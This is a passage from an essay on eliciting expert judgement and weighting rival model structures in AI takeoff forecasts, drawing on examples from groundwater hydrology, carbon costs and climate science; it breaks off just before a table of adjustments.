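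The first estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it, and with a standard error of about 0.1 the true value could be on either side. A σ of 2.58 also fails the test of removing the chips, because with equal shares it implies that about a third of research would continue without them. This value therefore can't hold at the extremes, even if it describes the past decade well.

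Whether the value is above or below 1 matters because of what Whitfill and Wu prove about growth with a fixed stock of chips. In Jones's growth equation, β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find and λ is the penalty for parallel work. The last column uses the values from Davidson and Houlden's median run.

| Elasticity σ | Condition for explosive growth | With λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and equal shares |
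|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find | Not met |
| Exactly 1 | λ/2 above β | Met, 0.30 against 0.25 |
| Above 1 | λ above β | Met, 0.60 against 0.25 |

A σ of 0.9 thus rules out an explosion that a σ of 1 allows. But this result applies to the very long run. At σ = 0.9, research effort can still rise several hundredfold before it reaches the ceiling, so a forecast of AI progress over one year might hardly change. The analyst should therefore ask experts both whether there is a ceiling and where it is.

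Work from 2026 has not settled the value. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive and say that nobody understands the differences between humans and AI systems well enough to write the function down. They instead use the local response, which is the percentage by which progress rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent. The local response is a sensible way to test whether progress is accelerating now. But all four columns of the first table have the same local response to labour at today's values, 0.5, so a single measurement cannot show how the curve continues beyond those values.

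*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1 for different research tasks, not for labour and computing power. It explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in computing for experiments and training. An expert who says that "the inputs are complements" could mean either the tasks or labour and computing power, and an analyst who put an elasticity for tasks into an equation for labour and computing power would be modelling the wrong relationship.

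### Fitting the graph to the description

Analysts tend to use the type of model they already know. Wilkerson and Smith think analysts should first listen to how the expert naturally describes the process and then choose a type of graph to match. They argue that the usual choice, a Bayesian network, often doesn't fit. Their examples come from American food programmes, and the AI examples in this table are analogies.

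| What the expert describes | Suitable graph | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that depend on one another | Bayesian network | Shortages of data and power that make a slowdown more likely |
| A story in which some events rule out others | Chain event graph | A company trains a system, tests it and may release it |
| Quantities that move together over time | Multi-regression dynamic model | Quarterly revenue, chips and capability |
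| A fixed amount that moves between places | Flow graph | Chips divided among training, experiments and customers |

In one case, people apply for food benefits, receive a decision and then use a payment card. A Bayesian network would require experts to give the probability that an office accepts an application from someone who never applied. They would find such questions absurd and waste time answering them. A chain event graph starts from a tree that contains only possible sequences of events, and merges the points after which events unfold in the same way.

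Another case follows meals from suppliers to summer meal sites. The total is fixed, so the number of meals one sponsor handles can be calculated from the numbers for all the others. A Bayesian network with no arrows between the sponsors would treat these numbers as unrelated. AI companies have a similar constraint, since a chip cannot serve customers and run an experiment at the same time. If a modeller gives each use of chips its own growth curve, the simulated company may use more chips than it owns, which a flow graph would prevent.

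Experts naturally talk about the arrows they drew in a Bayesian network. Wilkerson and Smith also have a good way to check the missing arrows, because the analyst can turn each one into a question about irrelevance. In a model of school breakfasts, the analyst might ask, "If you already know how many pupils eat breakfast, does the absence rate tell you anything more about their test results?" This question led the experts to add an arrow, because pupils who miss lessons do worse in exams.

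An AI version might be, "If you knew how many experiments a company ran last year, would knowing its number of chips help you predict its progress any better?" If the answer is yes, chips must also affect progress in some other way, perhaps through larger training runs. If it is no, the map shouldn't have a direct arrow from chips to progress. An expert asked only whether chips affect progress would say yes in both cases.

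Wilkerson and Smith argue convincingly that customised graphs can represent experts faithfully, but they rely on simplified case studies and don't test whether such graphs forecast better. They also say there is no full protocol yet for choosing among the types. Takeoff modellers will usually need equations for growth over time anyway, so the irrelevance questions and the check on fixed totals are probably the most useful parts.

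### Separate models or one larger model

When two experts give incompatible answers, the analyst can write two models or build one that contains both. The combined model may have a *switch* that selects one equation or the other, or an added parameter that reproduces each equation at a different value. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is such a parameter. A value near 0 gives fixed proportions, 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form, and a very large value makes the inputs interchangeable.

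The two ways of measuring computing power can also be combined by assuming that the size of a useful experiment grows in proportion to K^δ, where K is the computing power of the largest training run. Experiments never need to grow if δ = 0, as in Whitfill and Wu's first equation, and grow in proportion to the largest training run if δ = 1, as in their second. An expert who thinks both are too extreme can choose δ = 0.5, so that a hundredfold larger training run requires experiments only ten times as large.

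A larger model with a switch also lets the analyst change one assumption, keep everything else the same and attribute the whole difference in results to that change. Nobody could do this with the seventeen COVID-19 models. Cunningham and colleagues' version with economic feedback loops allows such a comparison, because its condition for self-sustaining acceleration reduces to the smaller model's condition when the effect of AI on output is zero.

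The drawback is that the extended model needs five more elasticities, including the response of the whole economy to AI capabilities. Switching can also make old parameter values wrong. An analyst who estimated β assuming that σ is 1 should re-estimate it before changing σ to 0.5, because the same history of research spending and progress then implies that ideas run out at a different rate.

Like q in the toy model, an added parameter covers only the alternatives that its formula can produce. Varying σ cannot represent researchers who replace chips easily up to a hundredfold increase but hardly at all beyond it, because σ is the same everywhere on the curve. It also cannot add a third input such as data, or make research advance in steps, which can determine whether growth becomes singular. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling on software has the same limitation. Setting the fall in r per doubling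 to zero restores the standard growth equation, but no setting makes returns hold steady for years and then collapse. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their choice is very specific.

A reasonable rule is to use switches for disagreements about one equation and separate models for disagreements about what to measure or where the model's boundary lies. If one expert thinks in terms of effective compute and another in terms of firms adopting AI, a combined model would probably force one of them to use the other's variables. Separate models also limit the effect of coding mistakes, because a bug in the shared code of one large model affects every setting of every switch.

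### Extracting networks from written arguments

Many people with interesting views on AI have written about them at length but will never sit for an interview. Language models can read such texts quickly and propose a causal network. *AMTAIR*, a master's thesis from 2025, tries to automate building networks like the one in the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). A language model first lists the factors in a text and the causal arrows between them, which a person can check. The software then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the language model looks for the answers in the text.

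The thesis applies the software to Carlsmith's argument about the risk from AI and reports that it found the main causal chain, but leaves systematic validation to future work. Its figure of 70 to 80 per cent structural accuracy is the level at which the tool might become useful, not a measured result. The claim about speed is also unclear. The main text says that the software took under two minutes to process a paper that had taken two people four to six hours each, while *Appendix N* describes the same comparison as a prediction.

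According to the thesis, those two people agreed closely about the paper's causal structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Such differences are plausible for a text that mostly uses words such as "may" and "probably". They also suggest that software shouldn't fill in numbers the writer never gave. In a small demonstration, the software converted the statement that people "usually" don't run a sprinkler when it rains into a 1 per cent probability of running it, though few people use "usually" to mean 99 per cent.

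An independent benchmark gives a better idea of accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested language models on building causal graphs from academic writing. The best model's average F1 score was 0.535. A model would score about that if it found 54 per cent of the correct items and 54 per cent of its own proposals were correct. Newer models may do better. The main difficulty was that real texts often imply a cause without stating it. A study might report that a group "spent more time training" and later "noticed improved attitudes", leaving the reader to infer that the first caused the second.

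The thesis's *Discussion* chapter describes a similar failure. If a sentence says that alignment may be possible but that commercial incentives work against it, the software might record two separate claims and miss the connection. Feedback loops are a worse problem for takeoff forecasts. The software accepts only networks without loops, so if a writer argues that better AI builds better AI, the software has to drop an arrow or reject the network. The two human readers also had trouble with passages about feedback.

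Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, use language models to fill in the unstated steps between a cause and its effect, sometimes combining the answers of several models. They check the proposed links against 1,560 cause-and-effect pairs that scientists have validated. This is a sensible test of whether a link is true, but an analyst eliciting an expert's model needs to know whether the expert believes it. A language model trained on the AI literature could easily fill a gap in a dissenter's argument with the conventional mechanism, and so remove the disagreement the analyst wanted to capture.

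An extracted network is therefore best treated as a draft for the writer to correct. Correcting a diagram takes much less time than an interview, and the analyst can attach two or three questions about missing arrows and possible loops. If the writer is unavailable, the analyst can run the extraction several times with different language models and reread the text wherever the networks differ. This catches random errors, but not a misreading that all the models share.

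## Giving weights to rival structures

An analyst who has turned several experts' accounts into equations ends up with several forecasts and has to decide how much each should count. Analysts usually give each model a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. In the logic tree for takeoff, for example, continuous feedback had a weight of 0.3. But people can mean quite different things by a weight of 0.3, and the meaning affects what the analyst should ask and what evidence should change the number.

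### What a weight means

A weight of 0.3 can't be the probability that the model is true, although that is the most natural reading, because everybody knows that the models are false. Nobody thinks that data improve exactly in step with algorithms, as the AI Futures Model assumes, or that a single exponent describes how research gets harder. If weights were probabilities of truth, an honest expert would have to give every model a weight of zero, and the models' forecasts couldn't be averaged.

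Nested models are a further problem because their probabilities can't be separate shares of one total. The toy model with a constant yearly gain is a special case, with q = 1, of the version in which each year's gain is q times the last. Whenever the constant-gain model is true, the general one is true too.

A weight can instead be the probability that a model is the best of the set. Ties aside, exactly one model is the best, so these weights add up to 1 even if every model is false. The analyst has to define "best", for example as having the smallest error in the predicted date of the automated coder. The weight only compares the models in the set, so a model with a weight of 0.9 may still be a bad one.

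A weight can also express how likely a model is to be adequate for the question at hand. The analyst might ask, "How likely is it that this model's date for the automated coder is within two years of the truth?" Several models may pass that test, or none, so the answers need not add up to 1. One expert might say 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three models, and another 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. If the analyst divides each set by its total before averaging, both experts get the same weights, and the result no longer shows that the second expert had a very low opinion of all three models. The analyst should therefore keep the original answers.

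Adequacy depends on the question. An expert who accepts the continuous power law with an exponent of 1.5 as adequate for predicting the date of the thousandfold mark should nearly always accept the A log A form too, because the two give such similar dates. The same expert may give them very different weights when the question is whether growth becomes singular. Treating weights as judgments of adequacy is probably the most useful reading for AI forecasts, because it allows for the possibility that every model is bad and because later events can show whether the expert was right. Most analysts who have collected weights used something closer to "best of the set".

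### Asking experts for weights

Hydrologists tried this with models of groundwater around Death Valley, a region that includes the Nevada Test Site and the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. The models need an estimate of recharge, the water that soaks down from the surface, because it affects where contaminated groundwater flows and how fast. In *Expert elicitation of recharge model probabilities*, Ye, Pohlmann and Chapman (2008) had experts judge five recharge models. One was a simple formula based on rainfall, two simulated how water moves through a watershed, one with run-off and one without, and two used the balance of chloride in the water.

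Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues report in *On Evaluation of Recharge Model Uncertainty* that seven experts each divided 100 per cent among the five models. Every weight fell between 5 and 45 per cent. The averages ranged from 11 per cent for the watershed model without run-off to 31 per cent for the version with run-off, which the experts considered more realistic. Since equal weights would be 20 per cent each, Ye and colleagues concluded that nobody could justify choosing one model and discarding the others.

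That conclusion is sensible, but the near-equal averages are weaker evidence of uncertainty than they look. The experts differed considerably, and averaging weights from people who favour different models makes the result more equal even if each person is fairly sure. An analyst should therefore publish the separate answers as well. For anyone who wants a single expert's weights, the 2008 article suggests taking the set with the lowest entropy, which it interprets as the set based on the most information. But low entropy only means that the expert concentrated the weight on a few models, which an overconfident expert would also do.

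Experts can also weight individual features of a model. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 estimates, from 147 studies, of the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They identified nine structural features that some of the models had. One, for example, lets warming reduce economic growth and not just the level of output, and another adds tipping points in the climate.

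They then sent a survey to the 176 people who wrote those studies. Sixty-eight replied, and 48 of them completed it. Respondents rated how far they agreed that papers with a given feature produce better estimates than papers without it, and a statistical model converted the ratings into the probability that a good model would include the feature. The average probabilities ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, while the same features appeared in the published literature with frequencies of only 0.02 to 0.23.

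Moore and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the published estimates and used it to predict what the estimates would be if the literature matched the experts' views on structure and on discounting (how much less future harm counts than present harm). The mean cost rose from $132 to $283 a ton.

This approach saves a lot of work. Nine yes-or-no features make 512 possible structures, and no expert could weight them all directly. An AI version might ask whether a takeoff model should include a limit on experiment compute, a minimum time to build each new system, or investors who respond to progress. But the carbon study also had difficulties that an AI study would share:

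- A respondent who rejects a feature may think that the effect isn't real, that existing papers model it badly, or that it rests on the wrong ethics. The survey could not separate these reasons.
- Some combinations of features are rare or missing in the literature. The machine-learning model averages over the nearest available ones and can't show how the features would interact. With only a handful of takeoff models, most combinations would be missing, so somebody would have to build them.
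- The method of reweighting matters a great deal. An alternative based on regression gave a mean of $633.

Another problem for the study is that the experts' own best estimates averaged $142 among those who answered completely, about half of the $283 that supposedly reflects the experts' views. Part of the gap may come from the other settings that Moore and colleagues changed, such as the discount rates, which they took from a different survey. But the experts may also not have worked out what their opinions on structure imply, or converting "agree" to a probability may have overstated those opinions. As with Ana's inconsistent probabilities, the obvious remedy is to show the experts the result and let them decide what to revise.

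Cotra weighted the alternatives herself in her 2020 report on AI timelines. Her anchors implied very different amounts of training compute, from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the anchor based on a human lifetime to 10⁵² at the high end of the anchor based on all of evolution. She gave 5 per cent to the lifetime anchor, 65 per cent to three anchors based on the size of the brain, 10 per cent to the genome anchor and 10 per cent to the evolution anchor. The last 10 per cent covered the possibility that AI would need more compute than any of them implied. These weights affect only the compute requirement. Everything else in the model had in effect a weight of 1, including the assumption that AI does not help with AI research.

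In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared whole models by asking eight staff members how likely they thought it was that each model's assumptions and methods were essentially accurate, then normalising and averaging their answers. The forecasts are now old, but the range of weights is instructive.

| Model | Basis of the forecast | Average weight | Range | Chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 |
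|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute needed to match the brain | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | The record of failed attempts so far | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | Discoveries still needed | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | When computers can simulate a scanned brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |

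With these figures, the staff member who most favoured biological anchors would get a combined chance of about 41 per cent by 2050, and the one who least favoured them would get about 16 per cent. They worked in the same organisation and were weighting the same five forecasts, but differed mainly over whether to trust models that detail the causes of AI progress or models based on historical frequencies.

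Epoch AI justified its average by treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold and multiplying it by the forecast under those assumptions. That calculation requires the assumptions to be mutually exclusive, but a model of brain simulation and a model of training compute can both be accurate because they are about different technologies. Epoch AI warns against taking the weights literally and describes them as a rough picture of relative trustworthiness. That caveat is fair, but it leaves unclear how to interpret the resulting 27 per cent chance by 2050.

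### Weighting experts by past performance

If experts disagree this much about the weights, an analyst might want to rely more on the better judges. Roger Cooke's classical model does this by testing the experts on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should over many questions fall into the four ranges 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The analyst compares the actual shares s with these expected shares p through

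D = 2M · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where M is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance.

If the correct answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times into an expert's four ranges, the expert's calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. An overconfident expert, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, scores about 0.002. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would have excluded 73 per cent of 322 experts in studies from before 2006.

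Researchers disagree about how much unequal weights improve on equal ones. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes the gains from more advanced weighting as marginal. Hanea and Nane agree that equal weights often do well for best estimates, but say that performance weights are better for expressing uncertainty. In a structural forecast, expressing uncertainty matters more than giving a best estimate.

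The larger problem for AI is the seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, ideally predictions in the same field that resolve soon after the elicitation. An organiser could ask for next quarter's data-centre spending or the score of a system due for release. But the method relies on good performance on the seeds carrying over to the questions of interest, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect this when the two kinds of question differ. They mention a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Judging whether compute will limit AI research is much more like the second task. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI forecasting has no stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against. So although seed questions may identify people whose ranges for next year's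 numbers can be trusted, they are poor grounds for trusting those people's weights on takeoff models.

### Updating weights with Bayes' rule

Evidence can also change the weights directly. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's earlier weight by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation under that model, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one structure predicts that the time horizon will double every 130 days and another predicts 90 days. Both start with a weight of 50 per cent. The next measurement gives 100 days, with a typical error of s days. If errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to

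exp(−(observed − predicted)² / 2s²)

With an error of 20 days, the relative likelihood of the observation is 0.88 under the 90-day structure and 0.32 under the 130-day structure. The observation is thus 2.7 times as likely under the 90-day structure, whose weight rises to 73 per cent. With an error of 40 days, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

| Case | Weight of the 90-day structure afterwards |
|---|---|
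| 100 days observed, error of 20 days | 73% |
| 100 days observed, error of 40 days | 56% |
| Error of 20 days, but a starting weight of only 20% | 40% |
| Error of 20 days, and the 90-day structure really predicts 90 give or take 30 | 62% |
| Four independent measurements of 100 days, each with an error of 20 | 98% |
| 200 days observed, error of 20 days | 0.01% |

The "give or take 30" case stands for a structure with uncertain parameters. Sampling the inputs spreads its predictions over a wider range, so the structure gains less weight when one of them is nearly right. Bayes' rule therefore penalises a flexible model without any extra adjustment.

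An observation of 200 days is far outside what either structure predicted, but the 130-day structure still gets 99.99 per cent of the weight because it was less wrong. The sensible conclusion is that both structures have failed, but an analyst who looked only at the weights would think the question settled. It is therefore worth checking each structure's fit on its own before comparing them.

The groundwater researchers updated their experts' weights this way, using 4,963 observations, mostly of water levels. They calculated the likelihoods from an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and usually penalises extra parameters.

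| Recharge model | Experts' average weight | After the data | After the data, from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall formula | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Watershed with run-off | 31% | 83% | 77% |
| Watershed without run-off | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Chloride, low-lying sediment excluded | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Chloride, low elevations also excluded | 20% | 17% | 23% |

The experts' opinions still made a difference of six percentage points after nearly 5,000 observations. Ye and colleagues see this as a reason to elicit those opinions carefully. They also say the final weights are valid only as comparisons.

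The zeros are suspect because the calculation in effect treats all 4,963 observations as separate pieces of evidence. The rainfall formula's squared errors were only about 24 per cent larger than those of the watershed model with run-off, yet the calculation makes the formula more than 10²⁰⁰ times less likely. The weights also depend on the choice of criterion. Two other criteria in the same study rank the second chloride model first, and with one of them, AIC, the same calculation would give that model a weight of about 99 per cent.

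In *A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty*, Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues had the same problem with 25 models, which combined the five recharge models with five interpretations of the local geology. Four criteria each gave nearly all the weight to two models, though not always the same two. The 25 models predicted very different flows of water, so the researchers thought that dropping 23 of them would hide real uncertainty. They switched to a rule that spreads the weight more evenly and lets the user choose how strongly the weights depend on fit. Under this rule, every model received between 1 and 14 per cent. They don't claim that it is theoretically better. Their decision was reasonable, but they chose the rule partly because they preferred the weights it produced.

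AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake with benchmarks. A single improvement in training may have raised all twenty of an AI system's scores, so they are not twenty independent tests of a growth equation. Similarly, four measurements do not justify the 98 per cent in the earlier table if they were all taken with the same faulty set of tasks.

### Observations that would separate AI models

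Ye and colleagues found that most of their data were useless for telling the models apart, because only about seven of the 59 observations in the area they cared about gave noticeably different errors under different models. They recommended collecting new data where the predictions disagree. An analyst can apply this advice to AI by running every model a year or two ahead and comparing the gap between their predictions with the likely measurement error.

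| Observation | One structure | Its rival | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in time horizon over one year | Constant four-month doublings: 8 times | Each doubling 10% shorter: 10.4 times | The gap is small compared with the error |
| The same over two years | 64 times | About 415 times | Tasks must be long enough |
| Research speed when AI multiplies labour by ten and chips stay fixed | Elasticity of 0.5: 1.8 times | Elasticity of 1: 3.2 times | Companies keep adding chips and rarely publish such data |
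| Time between successive AI systems | Approaches a minimum | Keeps shrinking | Release dates may not match development times |

One year of time-horizon data would barely distinguish constant from accelerating growth. The two predictions differ by a factor of 1.3, while METR's interval for a single system often extends by a factor of two in each direction. Some of the error is common to all systems and cancels out of a growth rate, but probably not enough to separate the two predictions clearly.

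After two years the predictions are far apart, but by then the measurement may have reached its limit. Starting from METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, constant doublings lead to a horizon of about 19 working weeks, and accelerating ones to about two and a half working years. If the available tasks can show only that a horizon is longer than, say, 20 hours, both predictions fit the result, so the likelihoods are equal and the weights don't change. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which is about when these two structures become easy to distinguish.

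Evidence from inside AI companies would help more. A company could test the elasticity of substitution by giving one team many more AI workers without more chips. The results would depend on how the company measured research speed, but the predictions for elasticities of 0.5 and 1 differ by a factor of 1.7 after only a tenfold rise in labour.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its *AI 2027* scenario made for 2025. It estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. This result is a good reason to lower estimates of the pace, but it is much weaker evidence about structure. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon would multiply by 4 between April and December 2025 if the doubling time stayed constant, and by 4.3 if each doubling took 10 per cent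 less time than the last. These figures are too close for any grading of that period to have distinguished the two curves.

A scenario also combines many assumptions, so slower progress than forecast in a given year could result from a parameter that was set too high, an omitted bottleneck or delayed investment. To update the weights on structures, forecasters would need to record each structure's predictions before the results arrive, including the range its uncertain parameters allow. Ideally, someone else would grade the predictions.

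### Related models

When every model gets equal weight, the total weight on an idea depends on how many versions of it somebody built. In the groundwater study, giving each of the five models 20 per cent puts 40 per cent on the watershed technique, 40 per cent on the chloride technique and 20 per cent on the rainfall formula. Dividing the weight equally among techniques would give each a third. Adding a slightly changed copy of a chloride model would raise that technique's share to half under equal model weights, although nobody had learned anything about groundwater. Jones's growth equation would gain weight in the same way if an analyst weighted every published takeoff model equally.

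Averaging by source removes the simplest kind of double counting. To describe the published estimates, Moore and colleagues drew a study at random and then one estimate from it, so a paper with fifty estimates counted no more than a paper with one. They also tried adjusting the sampling for shared authorship, and the distribution hardly changed. That is reassuring for their data, but authors who have never worked together can still use the same equations.

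Climate scientists face the same difficulty because research centres borrow one another's code. Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula in 2017 that rewards models for matching observations and reduces the weight of near-duplicates:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between model i and each other model j. The two σ values set how quickly the weights change with these distances. If three models fit equally well and two of them are identical, the identical models get 25 per cent each and the other gets 50 per cent. As the distance between the first two increases, all three weights approach one third.

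The formula depends on a sensible measure of distance between models. Climate scientists can compare models on maps of temperature and rainfall with thousands of values, so two models that match almost everywhere are probably related. Takeoff models produce only a few dates and probabilities, so two of them could forecast 2031 for entirely different reasons. That agreement should increase confidence in the date, but a formula that measured distance by forecast date would treat the two models as duplicates and reduce their weight.

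For AI, it makes more sense to judge models' similarity by what goes into them, such as their equations, data sources and authors. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the open problems in combining forecasts, so there is no standard method to copy. An analyst can at least put models with the same central equation on one branch, as in a SSHAC logic tree, and ask experts to weight the branches first. The analyst can also pick models from two different branches and ask, "If you learned that this model was badly wrong, how much less would you trust the other?" An expert who would trust the other much less should not treat the two models' agreement as independent support.

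## Allowing for structures nobody proposed

Experts can divide weight only among models that somebody has proposed, however carefully they do it. In 1954 American weapon designers expected their Castle Bravo test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because their model left out the contribution of one material, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

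Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, count the first case as a failure of the model and the second as a failure of the underlying theory. Elicitation might have caught the first, since other physicists might have thought of lithium-7 if asked, but no panel of Kelvin's contemporaries could have told him about radioactivity. AI forecasts may lack structures of both kinds, and for the second kind an analyst can only allow for the possibility that one is missing.

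### The soundness formula

Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues call an argument sound if its theory and model are adequate for the question and its calculations are correct, even if the model isn't true.

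Suppose a takeoff model gives a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within six months of the automated coder. The analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model's structure is seriously wrong, and would put the probability at 20 per cent in that case. The total is

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. Almost two thirds of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. The next table varies both of the analyst's guesses.

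| Chance of a serious flaw | Total if X then has a 1% chance | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 5% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Two quite different opinions produce 9.5 per cent, so an analyst who publishes only the total hides what she believes.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues calculate the chance of soundness by multiplying three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. For a takeoff model, the theory might be that effective compute determines what AI can do, the model would be the growth equations, and the calculations would be the code. Chances of 90, 80 and 97 per cent give about 70 per cent, the figure in the example. These numbers are invented, but they aren't too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project's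 April 2025 model turned out to have an unnoticed assumption about diminishing returns and a bug, and the group replaced it within nine months.

The probability of X if the argument fails is harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An American particle collider ran for five years under a safety analysis that put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom then pointed out that the analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival, even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to below one in a trillion. For AI, the analyst needs an estimate that doesn't depend on the suspect model, such as a survey or a revenue trend. Without one, the 20 per cent is another forecast from a model she hasn't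 written down.

The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the report, and the same chance of catastrophe if there is one, raise that probability about a thousandfold. The same chance of a flaw would hardly change a probability of 10 per cent. But with AI models, the chance of a flaw is so large that it can change moderate probabilities too. The correction also gives some probability to outcomes that a model excludes by construction. The analyst who sampled exponents for a power law gave zero probability to growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite. If she allows a 30 per cent chance that the power law is wrong, and a 40 per cent chance of such growth in that case, its probability rises to 12 per cent.

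Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about a model could just as well lower a probability as raise it, except near zero or 100 per cent, where the probability can hardly move any way but toward the middle. The formula doesn't show which way to move a median date, so the forecaster needs some other reason to make it earlier or later.

A second argument reduces the allowance if it is independent of the first. For example, if two models each have an independent 30 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 9 per cent. The chance is higher if the models could share a flaw, as two versions of Jones's growth equation might.

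### Reserving weight for "none of these"

The formula is easy to apply to a set of weighted models. The analyst might give the listed models 80 per cent of the weight and keep 20 per cent for "none of these". Cotra did something similar when she set aside 10 per cent for the possibility that AI would need more compute than any of her anchors implied.

Reserved weight needs a forecast of its own. Suppose the analyst reserves 20 per cent, and the listed models together give a 40 per cent chance of the automated coder by 2030. She can leave the reserved part open and report a range from 32 to 52 per cent, or fill it with a deliberately vague distribution or an outside forecast. If she drops it and scales the other weights up to 100 per cent, she assumes that the missing models would on average give the same forecast as the listed ones, which is the assumption she reserved weight to avoid.

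The reserve is particularly useful when new data arrive. The two structures predict that the time horizon doubles every 90 days and every 130 days respectively, with a measurement error of 20 days. An observed doubling time of 200 days fits neither, but Bayes' rule still gave the second structure nearly all the weight. Suppose instead that each structure starts with 45 per cent and "none of these" with 10 per cent, with that 10 per cent spread evenly over doubling times of up to 400 days.

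| Observed doubling time | 90-day structure | 130-day structure | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 days | 71% | 26% | 2% |
| 200 days | 0% | 7% | 93% |

After 200 days the weights show that the list has failed, which is a reason to go back to the experts. The reserve's exact weight depends on how vague the reserve is, and would rise only to 56 per cent if it covered doubling times of up to 4,000 days. The reserve also can't supply the missing model, so the forecast after such a surprise mostly reflects ignorance.

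### Discrepancy terms

A discrepancy term treats the model as roughly right and adds an explicit error:

reality = model output + δ

The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the best-known version in 2001. They estimate δ by comparing a computer model with field measurements, allowing for measurement error.

For a timeline, it is natural to let δ multiply the waiting time. Suppose input sampling gives a median wait of six years and an 80 per cent interval from four to nine. The analyst also thinks the equations themselves could be off by a factor of two in either direction, again with 80 per cent confidence. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

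exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.2

and the interval widens to between 2.7 and 13.4 years. The median stays at six unless the analyst thinks that models of this type tend to be early or late.

Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley, who work on health economics, add discrepancy terms to a model's intermediate results. This makes the questions to experts more specific and shows which part of the model contributes most to the uncertainty. Davidson and Houlden did something similar informally when they lowered the initial speed-up from the 15-fold given by their equations to a median of 8. In effect, they multiplied an intermediate result by about a half before using it in later steps.

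Discrepancy terms assume that a model's past errors indicate its future ones. That is plausible when the model is used under conditions like those in which it was tested, but nobody has yet observed a takeoff. Discrepancy terms also work better when the model's structure is nearly right than when the true structure is wholly different. For example, no multiplier on a six-year wait can represent an index that levels off at 90 and never reaches 100. A weight reserved for unproposed structures can cover that possibility, so an analyst might reasonably use both methods, provided she doesn't allow for the same doubt twice.

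### How the AI Futures forecasters adjust their model

AI forecasters mostly adjust their model's output by judgement, considering what the model leaves out and then settling on an all-things-considered forecast. The AI Futures Project publishes both the model's output and the adjusted forecast. This table shows some of its adjustments from December 2025, and those that Brendan Halstead, another of its modellers, made in August 2026.

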